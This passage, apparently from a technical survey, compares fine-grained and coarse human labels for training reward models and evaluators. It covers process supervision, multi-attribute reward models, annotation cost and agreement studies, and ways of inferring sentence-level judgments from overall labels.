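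This is good evidence for the weaker claim, because only the detail of the labels differed, while the solutions and the annotator stayed the same. Success was measured by correct final answers, not simply by agreement with the large evaluator. The experiment did not compare equal amounts of human work. However, the human annotators stopped at the first mistake, and Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, judging a whole solution also means looking for its first mistake. On that argument, marking where the error is takes almost no extra work.

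They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. Most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, so learning that one more is wrong provides little information. If 95% of solutions fail, a "wrong" label carries 0.07 bits. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake adds 3.3 bits.

An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final-answer error rates in grade-school mathematics, although process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the difference between that study's results and their own. In their experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as its data grew.

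Later work has weakened the practical conclusion. In the best-of-eight test by Gadetsky and colleagues, evaluators trained on step labels and those trained on outcomes performed almost equally well. Lightman and colleagues had also written that there was no simple way to automate process supervision, but Math-Shepherd soon produced step labels without human annotators. The 2023 result therefore supports training on step verdicts more firmly than it supports paying people to write them.

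### Marked errors in long answers

Wu and colleagues first tested the idea outside mathematics by training GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. The team sampled four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among the four, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for GPT-2 before this training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards.

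The result is striking, but it isn't about annotation. Write $P(y_{\le j})$ for the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences and $L$ for the number of sentences. The sentence rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[P(y_{\le j-1})-P(y_{\le j})\big]=P(y_{\le 0})-P(y_{\le L}),$$

which differs from the single reward only by an amount that doesn't depend on the continuation. If the three sentences of a text bring its toxicity from 0 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. Their total is −0.6, and most of the penalty falls on the second sentence, where it belongs. The same detector supplied both rewards, and nobody labelled anything in more detail. An evaluator that can score unfinished text can therefore provide much of the benefit of located feedback, whatever labels it learned from.

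The second experiment did involve finer labels. Annotators read answers of a few sentences to factual questions and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, so the team recorded irrelevance per clause, falsehood per sentence and omissions for the whole answer. A separate reward model learned each kind of error. The model that wrote the answers then received, at its $t$-th token, the reward

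$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k\sum_{j}\mathbf 1[t=T_j^k]\,R_k(x,y,j)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives the $j$-th segment, $T_j^k$ is the position where that segment ends, and $w_k$ is a weight that the developer sets. The last term penalises drifting from the original model. In that term, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it.

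For comparison, the same annotators also compared four answers to each question, judging all six possible pairs. Marking errors in one answer and comparing four answers each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the finer labels were no more expensive here. Annotators also agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better. In both human and automatic evaluation, the model trained with three detailed rewards made fewer errors of every kind than the model trained on preferences.

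However, the two models differed in the timing of their rewards as well as in their labels. The detailed rewards arrived throughout the answer, while the preference reward arrived at the end, and the toxicity experiment shows that timing alone can matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues showed that detailed labels and more frequent rewards together work better at equal cost, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement came from the annotation.

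### Common features and rare ones

A more general argument for detailed labels comes from research on image classifiers. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that a network trained on coarse labels learns the features most examples of a class share and neglects rare features.

Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs, and the training set has 1,000 photos of cats, 100 from each of ten breeds. Nearly every photo shows the ears, which are enough to identify a cat. Each breed also has distinctive fur. With the labels "cat" and "dog", 1,000 photos strengthen the network's response to cat ears, but only 100 strengthen its response to Persian fur, so the response to ears grows about ten times as fast. Once the network can classify the training photos correctly by the ears, the loss is small and learning nearly stops.

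With breed labels, the ears and the fur appear equally often within the class "Persian", so the two responses grow at similar speeds. To answer the original question, the network picks the most likely breed and reports its species. Now suppose that learning stops when the two responses add up to 5.5, and that a test photo shows only a Persian's fur, with a background pattern that gives "dog" a score of 0.8:

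| Training labels | Response to ears | Response to Persian fur | Verdict on the close-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 5.0 | 0.5 | dog, because 0.5 is less than 0.8 |
| Breed | 2.75 | 2.75 | cat, because 2.75 is more than 0.8 |

Both networks do well on ordinary photos. They differ only on the hard one, where the common feature is missing.

Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network. With coarse labels, its error on hard examples stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training, while with fine labels its error becomes small on both easy and hard examples. The proof assumes error-free labels and a training set with no hard examples, which exaggerates the effect, as they acknowledge.

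By this argument, if most bad health answers are vague or badly written, an evaluator trained on good-or-bad labels can do well by detecting poor writing. It would then approve answer B, which reads well but makes a false claim about ibuprofen. If an annotator marked some answers as "bad because false", false claims would be as prominent in that group as clumsy prose is in the whole set.

Labels can also be too fine. Hong and colleagues pretrained networks to sort photos of living things into fine categories, then trained them to sort photos into 11 broad groups. Error fell as the number of pretraining categories increased to around 1,000, then rose again. Random categories gave the worst results. Clustering photos within each broad group produced better categories than clustering the whole dataset, because the latter could mix photos from different groups.

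In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the benefit varies. They split the loss for fine labels into the coarse loss and a loss that penalises confusion within a coarse class, $L_{\text{fine}}=L_{\text{coarse}}+L_{\text{intra}}$. If a network gives a photo of a Persian cat a probability of 0.3 for "Persian", 0.6 for "Siamese" and 0.1 for dogs, the coarse loss is only $-\ln 0.9=0.11$, while the loss within the class is $-\ln(0.3/0.9)=1.10$. Training will therefore mostly teach the network to separate Persians from Siamese, which may or may not help it separate cats from dogs.

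Whether fine labels help depends on what the team calls boundary redundancy, which is how irrelevant the fine distinctions are to the coarse one. In one test, the coarse classes were animals and vehicles. A network can separate these without telling cats from dogs, and fine labels never helped. In another, the team put cats and trucks in one class and dogs and cars in the other. The network then had to tell cats from dogs, and fine labels helped consistently. For groupings in between, fine labels helped when training data were scarce relative to the size of the network and could hurt when data were plentiful.

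### From image classifiers to language models

These results apply only partly to evaluators built on language models. The theory of Hong and colleagues begins with random weights, when the network responds equally weakly to every feature. A pretrained language model can already represent the difference between a false claim and clumsy prose, so coarse labels only have to teach it how much that difference matters. A similar problem can still arise if clumsy prose explains nearly all the labels, because the data then barely constrain the weight on false claims. Some of the caption heads learned the wrong cue even though they were built on a large pretrained model.

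The labels also have a different structure. Every Persian is a cat, but an accurate answer may be good or bad overall, so an accuracy score is not a subclass of the verdict. A type of failure, such as "bad because false", is closer to a breed. "Bad" covers failures that have little in common, like the class of cats and trucks, which suggests that labelling the type of failure could help. This is only an analogy, because Pirovano and colleagues left transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, to future work. They also found that the pattern changed again in AlexNet, the largest network they tried, so extrapolating to models with billions of parameters is risky.

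### Tracing a failure back to its step

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) most clearly states the stronger claim, that coarse labels can be hopeless. Emadi proves that the number of final outcomes someone must see to detect a fault at a given step can grow exponentially with the distance between that step and the end.

Imagine that after each step a solution is either on track or off track, and that every later step switches it from one to the other with probability $p$. A fault at an early step changes the odds of being on track at that point, but each later step blurs the difference. Emadi measures it by the chi-squared divergence,

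$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z\frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ give the probability of each state $z$ with and without the fault. Every step multiplies this divergence by at most a factor $\eta$, which in the example is $(1-2p)^2$. If the divergence is $\Delta^2$ just after the suspect step and $m$ steps remain, the number of outcomes $n$ must satisfy

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{m}\Delta^2},$$

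where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable sum of the two error rates, for false alarms and for missed faults. The bound applies when $\eta^m\Delta^2$ is at most 1.

With $p=5\%$, $\eta$ is 0.81. For $\Delta^2=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, detecting a fault takes at least 270 outcomes if it occurs 20 steps before the end, and about 1.25 million if it occurs 60 steps before. Solving the inequality for $m$ gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of outcomes could reveal a fault. For 10,000 outcomes, it is about 37 steps.

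Running many attempts from the same point has limited benefit because the attempts tend to share mistakes. If their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then $W$ attempts are equivalent to only $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model on grade-school mathematics, so even unlimited attempts would be equivalent to about two independent ones. Checking intermediate steps is more effective because a fault then has to remain visible only until the next check. When every step degrades the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best, so an annotator does not need to label every step.

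This seems to contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which shows that outcome labels need not be much worse than step labels. Emadi's explanation is that the theorem requires good coverage, while in long chains of reasoning the coverage measure grows exponentially with length. Emadi's bound also applies to a test that uses only final outcomes, whereas the learner in the theorem reads every step and fits a reward function to them. In addition, a pretrained model that spots an arithmetic slip in the text doesn't need the outcome to detect it.

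The goals also differ, since the theorem is about choosing a policy that earns a high total reward and Emadi's bound is about finding a faulty step. In the example, being off track 60 steps before the end changes the chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points, because later steps will probably have switched the solution between on track and off track several times. Missing such a fault makes almost no difference to someone who cares only about final answers, but it matters much more to someone who wants the reasoning itself to be sound. Lightman and colleagues want sound reasoning, since they argue that rewarding reasoning that people endorse is safer than rewarding outcomes.

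Outcomes are more informative where mistakes can't be repaired. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and any mistake is fatal, 37% of solutions succeed. A fault at the first step reduces that to zero, and ten outcomes would usually be enough to reveal the drop. Emadi uses the same numbers to warn against adding up step scores. A process that is right on 99 steps out of 100 looks nearly perfect by that measure but still fails most of the time. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Emadi confirmed the decay only on synthetic chains, so how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning is still unknown.

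A second lower bound doesn't depend on length. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem for a learner that collects its own data, where the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. Known algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if they receive a reward for each step, but any algorithm that receives only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in $d$.

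The same paper also shows that outcome supervision needs a number of attempts only polynomial in the number of steps when some fixed distribution of data would cover everything that the candidate policies might do. But the algorithm that achieves this updates its reward model and its estimates of future reward together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it gathers no useful data. Developers often train an evaluator first and then optimise against it, so this failure may be more relevant to them than the exponential bound, which concerns a worst case.

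### Scoring many dimensions

Developers also lose information about how much better one response is than another when they turn ratings into preferences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They also want to see why a response scored well, so that if 60% of a score came from length, a developer could notice this and correct it.

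Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code style, using ratings from eight datasets. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each score counts, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem. Because most scores rise with length, the team subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

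$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{19}g_i(x)\,\big(r_i-\lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}\big),$$

where $r_i$ is a predicted score, $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$, and $\lambda_i$ is the value that removes the correlation with verbosity.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, nearly matching a reward model more than 40 times its size. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its internal representations scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on easy chat questions fell slightly.

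This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detailed labels. The gating network was trained on ten additional sets of preferences, including 80,000 pairs derived from PRM800K, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning. The team did not train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on all the same data, so ArmoRM had no matched coarse baseline. Its design also lends some support to the opposing view, because the team predicted the 19 scores by adding a single linear layer to an unchanged Bradley–Terry model. The information that layer used to distinguish the dimensions was therefore already present in a model trained on coarse preferences.

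Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger example, *Qwen-Image-Bench*, for generated images. They worked with artists to define 56 narrow criteria, such as text accuracy and anatomy, and grouped them under five headings. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees scored more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs. At least three annotators scored each pair, marking every criterion relevant to the prompt as fail, pass, excellent or not applicable. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on these labels into a judge that scores all 56 criteria.

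The detail makes the scores much more useful for diagnosis. Two versions of the image generator Seedream, 4.5 and 5.0, have almost the same overall score (56.8 and 57.2), but the newer version is nearly five points better at creative work and nearly two points worse at basic image quality. The best generator scores above 90 on graphic design, yet no generator scores above 21 on anatomy.

To test the judge, expert reviewers rated images from 1 to 10 under each of the five headings. The judge's overall ranking of 18 generators had a Spearman correlation with theirs of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. These correlations are high, but as with the WHBench judges, a good ranking of systems doesn't show that the scores for individual items are reliable. The experts also gave ratings only for the five headings, so their ratings can't be used to check the accuracy of the 56 separate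 scores.

Li and colleagues report no matched coarse baseline in their main results either. They could create one from their existing data by reducing each set of scores to a single overall label and training the same model on those labels. If the resulting judge ranked the 18 generators just as well, the detailed labels would still be valuable for diagnosis but would have added nothing to the ranking.

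## The case that the answer depends on budget, noise and the choice of attributes

Other researchers think neither kind of label is better in general. In their view, fine-grained labels help when annotators reliably score the attributes that determine quality. Otherwise, the developer would get a better evaluator by spending the same money on coarse labels for more examples. For instance, the eighty annotators behind Qwen-Image-Bench could have given overall scores to many more images than they could grade on dozens of criteria.

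### Attributes of generated images

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators of generated images either on an overall label alone or with the help of attribute labels. They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made from about 1,300 prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background or a presentation slide. The team then converted the average rating into a good-or-bad label.

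The detail consisted of twelve attributes. PaLI, a vision-language model from 2022, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. For the other four, an automatic method checked whether the image matched the objects, properties, actions and relations in the prompt.

The coarse evaluator was a small neural network that predicted the overall label directly from a numerical representation $x$ of the image and prompt. The detailed evaluator worked in two stages:

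$$\hat a_k=\sigma(f_k(x)),\qquad \hat q=\sigma\Big(w_0+\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_k\hat a_k\Big).$$

The first stage learned to predict each attribute $a_k$. The second learned the weights $w_k$ from the people's overall labels, so the detailed evaluator had the same human labels as the coarse evaluator plus twelve more labels per image. The coarse evaluator still had a higher ROC-AUC on held-out images. Combining image attributes with attributes of the match to the prompt worked better than image attributes alone, but still did worse than the coarse evaluator.

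The difference almost disappeared when people judged the evaluators' choices. The team generated new images, selected 194 pairs on which the two evaluators disagreed strongly, and asked three people about each pair. The coarse evaluator's choice got 25.6% of the votes and the detailed evaluator's got 24.9%, a difference of about four votes out of 582. The other 49.5% were "unsure". People were unsure even more often about five of the eight image attributes. They could not decide which image was more disturbing in 83.2% of votes, or which was funnier in 98.6%, so labels for attributes like these would be a poor use of an annotation budget.

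Collins and colleagues then tested whether the choice of attributes was the problem. They replaced the human ratings with labels from a decision tree, which labelled an image good or bad from PaLI's answers on three attributes (photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic). An evaluator that learned those three attributes beat one that learned only the tree's labels. Adding the remaining image attributes helped little more, and an evaluator that learned only the remaining ones did far worse.

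### Why the detailed evaluator may have lost

A weighted sum may be too simple a way to combine attributes. Photorealism might improve a slide but spoil a T-shirt, and the team had averaged ratings across such purposes. But the second experiment used the same two-stage design to imitate a decision tree, which isn't a weighted sum, and detailed annotation still helped. Using a weighted sum therefore can't be enough to make the approach fail, although the tree's three yes-or-no questions are much easier to imitate than human taste.

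A bigger problem is that the detailed evaluator's final score depends on only twelve numbers. If people liked an image for its composition, the coarse evaluator could learn this from the representation, but the detailed one could not unless one of the twelve attributes reflected it. The first experiment therefore shows that these attributes were a poor substitute for predicting the overall label directly, though they might still have been useful as an addition. A developer could train one network to predict both the attributes and the overall label, and would still be able to see why an output scored well, which is the main attraction of scoring many dimensions.

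The source of the attribute labels is also a serious weakness. In the first experiment, the overall label averaged nine people's ratings, while each attribute label came from a model whose judgments of images may differ from people's. In the second experiment, PaLI could not be wrong, because its answers defined the standard. The experiments therefore differ both in how reliable the labels were and in whether the attributes were the right ones, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the results. They also don't show how well attribute labels from people would have worked.

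### Preferences and ratings of the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, also from 2024, used human labels throughout. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on either the ratings or the preferences that annotators had given to the same responses, and tested the results on RewardBench:

| Type of evaluator | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Preference, direction only | 91.5 |
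| Scalar | Preference with strength | 92.7 |
| Scalar | Helpfulness rating | 93.0 |
| Scalar | Ratings on five dimensions | 92.4 |
| Scalar | Helpfulness rating first, then preference with strength | 93.7 |
| Generative | Preference, direction only | 90.0 |
| Generative | Preference with written reasons | 88.1 |

The score was 0.6 points lower with four more dimensions than with the helpfulness rating alone, a difference that could easily be chance on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Preferences and ratings worked about equally well once training used the strength of the preference, and combining the two worked best. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the annotation matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

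The written reasons are an exception, because a judge trained to reproduce them did worse than one trained only on which response was better. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and let annotators write freely, so more data or more structured reasons might give a different result.

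The study also shows that a reliable coarse label can require several annotations. Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the team kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear favourite. This filtering removed about 30% of the pairs. Since three to five people had judged each pair, each usable preference required more than four annotations on average.

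Noise can also be a reason to train on comparisons even when the annotators gave ratings. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) used a Bradley–Terry loss to train a translation evaluator that outputs a scalar score, unlike the generative judge Remedy-R. They compared it with COMET-22, which was built on the same language model but trained to predict ratings. ReMedy ranked 85.8% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as people did, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. On individual translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%.

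ReMedy learned from coarse labels, but Tan and Monz derived those labels from existing, finer ratings. They paired translations and, on the 100-point scale, kept a pair only if its ratings differed by at least 25 points. Such a threshold removes much of the noise. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two equally good translations will differ by 25 points or more only about 8% of the time. The threshold may explain why pairs made from ratings worked well for ReMedy but poorly in the early HelpSteer2 experiments.

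ReMedy's loss also required a larger gap between scores when the ratings were further apart. In a test with a larger version of ReMedy, this requirement made little difference to average accuracy, which was 72.9% without it and 72.5% with it. A penalty on extreme scores mattered far more. Without it, scores drifted upwards during training, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not prevent, and accuracy was only 65.9%.

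### A budget of 12,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 equally priced judgments. The developer could buy one overall score for each of 12,000 answers, or scores on twelve attributes for each of 1,000 answers. A simple model shows which is better.

Suppose an answer's true quality is the average of the $m$ attributes that matter, and the evaluator is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the text. If the developer fits the weights by least squares to $n$ labels whose noise has variance $v$, the evaluator's average squared error is about $dv/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

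Write $v_o$ for the noise variance of an overall score and $v_a$ for that of an attribute score. The errors in one answer's attribute scores may be correlated, for instance because of a halo effect, and $\rho$ is that correlation. Averaging the $m$ relevant scores then gives a label with noise variance $v_a[1+(m-1)\rho]/m$. Finally, let $N$ be the number of overall scores that the budget would buy, and let $c$ be the price of a full set of attribute scores divided by the price of one overall score. The budget then covers attribute scores for $N/c$ answers, and the two errors are

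$$E_{\text{coarse}}=\frac{d\,v_o}{N},\qquad E_{\text{fine}}=\frac{c\,d\,v_a\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m\,N}+b,$$

where $b$ is the error from any part of quality that the attributes leave out. If they leave out nothing, detail is the better purchase when

$$\frac{v_a}{v_o}<\frac{m}{c\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}.$$

When all twelve attributes matter, the noise is equal and the errors are independent, the result is an exact tie. Averaging twelve scores makes the label for each answer twelve times less noisy (in variance), but the developer has twelve times fewer answers. With 100 features and a noise variance of 1, both errors are 0.0083. Changing one assumption at a time breaks the tie:

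| Change | Error with attribute labels | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0083 | tie |
| Standard deviation of attribute noise is half as large | 0.0021 | attributes |
| Standard deviation of attribute noise is twice as large | 0.033 | overall scores |
| Only three of the twelve attributes matter | 0.033 | overall scores |
| Errors in the attribute scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.054 | overall scores |
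| All twelve attribute scores cost as much as four overall scores | 0.0028 | attributes |

If only three attributes matter and the developer knows which, labeling 4,000 answers on just those three restores the tie. A missing attribute is harder to fix because a larger budget does not reduce $b$. If the omission adds 0.05 to the squared error, overall scores are better for any budget above 2,000 judgments. The evaluator that learned the wrong attributes in Collins and colleagues' second experiment had this problem.

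In the model, the developer already knows how to weight the attributes, but in practice learning the weights takes some overall labels too. The model also leaves out rare failures. A fault that affects 1% of answers will appear about 120 times among 12,000 answers but only about ten times among 1,000. But an overall score doesn't identify the fault, so an evaluator may learn little from those 120 cases.

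### What detail costs and how well annotators agree

Attribute scores usually cost less than the equal-price assumption implies, because the annotator has to study the output anyway. In Collins and colleagues' study, people took an average of 52.7 seconds to choose the image they preferred and between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds to compare a pair on one attribute. Comparing a pair on all eight attributes took 186 seconds, about as long as 3.5 overall judgments. If all eight mattered equally and the errors were independent, attribute scores would be the better use of annotation time unless their noise variance was more than 2.3 times that of an overall judgment. If only three of the eight mattered, the limit would be 0.85 times.

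For long texts, fine-grained annotation can take very little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, and the time rose by 9%, to 455 seconds, when annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. This fits the study by Wu and colleagues, where marking errors in one answer took about as long as comparing four.

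CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. The team points out that nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so an unmarked passage does not imply approval. This is still a problem for an evaluator, because training would normally treat unmarked text as correct. The team avoided this by having a model rewrite the disliked passages and training a chatbot to prefer the new versions. People liked this chatbot better than one trained on plain choices between answers, but that does not show that the marks would make a better evaluator.

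Detailed annotation costs more when it requires specialists. The standard way to annotate translations is to mark every error and classify it by type and severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that this can cost up to ten times as much as a plain score, partly because trained annotators can charge twice as much. They timed a simpler format in which annotators mark where errors occur and whether each is minor or major, but don't name the type, then give an overall score. The typical time per passage fell from 49 to 34 seconds. Agreement between two groups of annotators was also higher, with a rank correlation of 0.25 instead of 0.12, although the two groups using the full scheme had worked with different software, which may account for some of the difference.

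Comparisons often produce better agreement than separate ratings, but not because they are coarse. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three formats. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
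|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The most detailed format had the best agreement. Seeing both translations side by side helped annotators treat the same error consistently. When an error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it produced more than twice as many ties.

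Separate ratings are noisy partly because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. Comparisons brought individual rankings closer to the consensus. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the eight participants judged captions more consistently by comparing them, but not significantly faster, since reading took up much of the roughly ten seconds per judgment.

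Whether detail makes labels more reliable also depends on the evaluation dimension. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, asked six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or by language models. The physicians rated correctness, relevance and the communication of risks, either for the whole answer or for up to six sentences separately. Whole-answer ratings took 239 seconds and sentence ratings 460. This is how well the physicians agreed, on a version of kappa:

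| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The gain for correctness may look larger than it is, because this kappa does not adjust for how common each rating is, and nearly all the sentences were correct, which makes agreement easy. But rating sentences also seems to have reduced a bias against the doctors' answers, which were shorter than the language models' answers. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when the physicians rated whole answers, compared with 0.99 when they rated sentences. Rating three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

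For relevance, Bologna and colleagues recommend whole-answer ratings, because a sentence may be relevant only in context. Neither format worked well for risks. When the team combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, agreement on risks dropped from 0.43 to 0.27, hardly better than for whole-answer ratings. To notice that answer A omits ibuprofen's danger to the kidneys, an annotator has to think of that risk unprompted. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving annotators a checklist of risks to look for.

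## Whether detailed judgments can be recovered from coarse labels

Detailed labels can be slow to collect and hard to agree on, so some researchers try to infer them from overall labels. Suppose response $i$ consists of parts $x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik}$, such as sentences or steps. A function $f$ gives each part a hidden score, and the developer sees only

$$Y_i=A\big(f(x_{i1}),\dots,f(x_{ik})\big),$$

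where the rule $A$ combines the hidden scores into an overall label. The overall labels determine the detail when $f$ is the only candidate function that reproduces every $Y_i$. This can happen because $f$ depends only on content, so a sentence has the same score in every response that contains it.

### When overall labels determine the detail

Machine learning has studied two versions of this problem for decades. In multiple instance learning, a group is positive if at least one item in it is positive, so $A$ is the maximum. If wrong sentences count as positive, a response is bad when it contains at least one wrong sentence. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) used this framework to learn the sentiment of single sentences from labels on whole documents. In learning from label proportions, the developer knows what share of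 a group is positive but not which items are, so $A$ is the average.

The table below shows two ways of arranging the same five sentences about ibuprofen into three responses. Four of the sentences are true: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it can make some tablets less effective, it can harm the kidneys, and a pharmacist can check the combination. The fifth, that a double dose is harmless, is false.

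| Response | Solvable arrangement | Label | Ambiguous arrangement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure, tablets, pharmacist | good | pressure, tablets, kidneys | good |
| 2 | tablets, kidneys, pharmacist | good | pressure, pharmacist, double dose | bad |
| 3 | pressure, pharmacist, double dose | bad | kidneys, pharmacist, double dose | bad |

In the solvable arrangement, all four true sentences appear in the two good responses, so the double dose must be the error in response 3. In the ambiguous arrangement, the pharmacist and the double dose always appear together, so either sentence could be false, or both. Knowing that two thirds of each bad response is correct rules out "both" but doesn't show which one is false. Even ten thousand more responses with the same pairing would not help, but one good response that mentions the pharmacist would show that the double dose is the error.

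Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, turn this into a general condition. There must be a constant $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of faultless parts that occurs at all,

$$\frac{P(\text{the response is bad and contains a part from }S)}{P(\text{the response is good and contains a part from }S)}\le M.$$

This condition means that anything faultless must also appear reasonably often in good responses. The pharmacist sentence in the ambiguous arrangement violates it because that sentence appears only in bad responses. When the condition holds, they prove that only the true labels minimize a suitable training loss. The proof assumes that the rule $A$ is exactly right and that data are unlimited.

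The condition covers which parts of an answer are faulty, but not what is wrong with them. If every answer with a false claim is also badly organised, an evaluator that penalises only false claims fits the overall labels as well as one that penalises only poor organisation, so the labels cannot separate the two faults.

Group proportions can also make it possible to learn about individuals when binary group labels do not. *Learning about individuals from group statistics* (Kück and de Freitas, 2005) gives the example of an election in which 73% of one district, 25% of another and 85% of a third vote for the same party. Multiple instance learning labels a group positive if it has at least one positive member, so all three districts get the same label and nothing can be learned about individual voters. A model given the percentages and some facts about each voter can learn who tends to support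 the party. In a synthetic test with three mixed groups of 16 to 20 items, percentages like these were enough to recover roughly where the positive items lay.

Binary labels are more useful when many groups contain no positive items. Kück and de Freitas built 75 groups of eight items, 62 of them entirely negative. The ROC-AUC for individual items was 0.885 with binary labels and 0.922 with proportions. Even rough guesses at the proportions improved most of their classifiers for regions of photographs.

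Long answers resemble the election. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only about 13% of 40-sentence answers are free of errors. The label "contains an error" then applies to the other 87%, so an annotator's estimate of how much of the answer is wrong would be far more informative.

### From responses to sentences

Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, apply both frameworks to text. Their model predicts a probability $\hat y(x)$ that sentence $x$ is good, and training minimises

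$$L=\lambda_0L_{\text{group}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{point}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{pair}},$$

where the weights add up to 1. The group term is the cross-entropy between a response's label and the combined prediction for its sentences. Depending on the task, the combined prediction is their minimum, maximum or average. If annotators only compared two responses, with combined scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model predicts that they prefer the second with probability $s_2/(s_1+s_2)$.

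The other two terms add information that the labels lack. The point term pulls each $\hat y(x)$ towards a rough guess, $p_x=\tfrac12(1+\cos(x,u))$, where the cosine measures how similar the sentence is to a reference text $u$, such as the question or the source document. The pair term is

$$\big|p_{xz}-\hat y(x)\hat y(z)\big|\cdot\big|p_{xz}-(1-\hat y(x))(1-\hat y(z))\big|,$$

where $p_{xz}$ is close to 1 for two sentences $x$ and $z$ with similar embeddings (numerical representations). For such a pair, the term is small when both sentences are good or both are bad.

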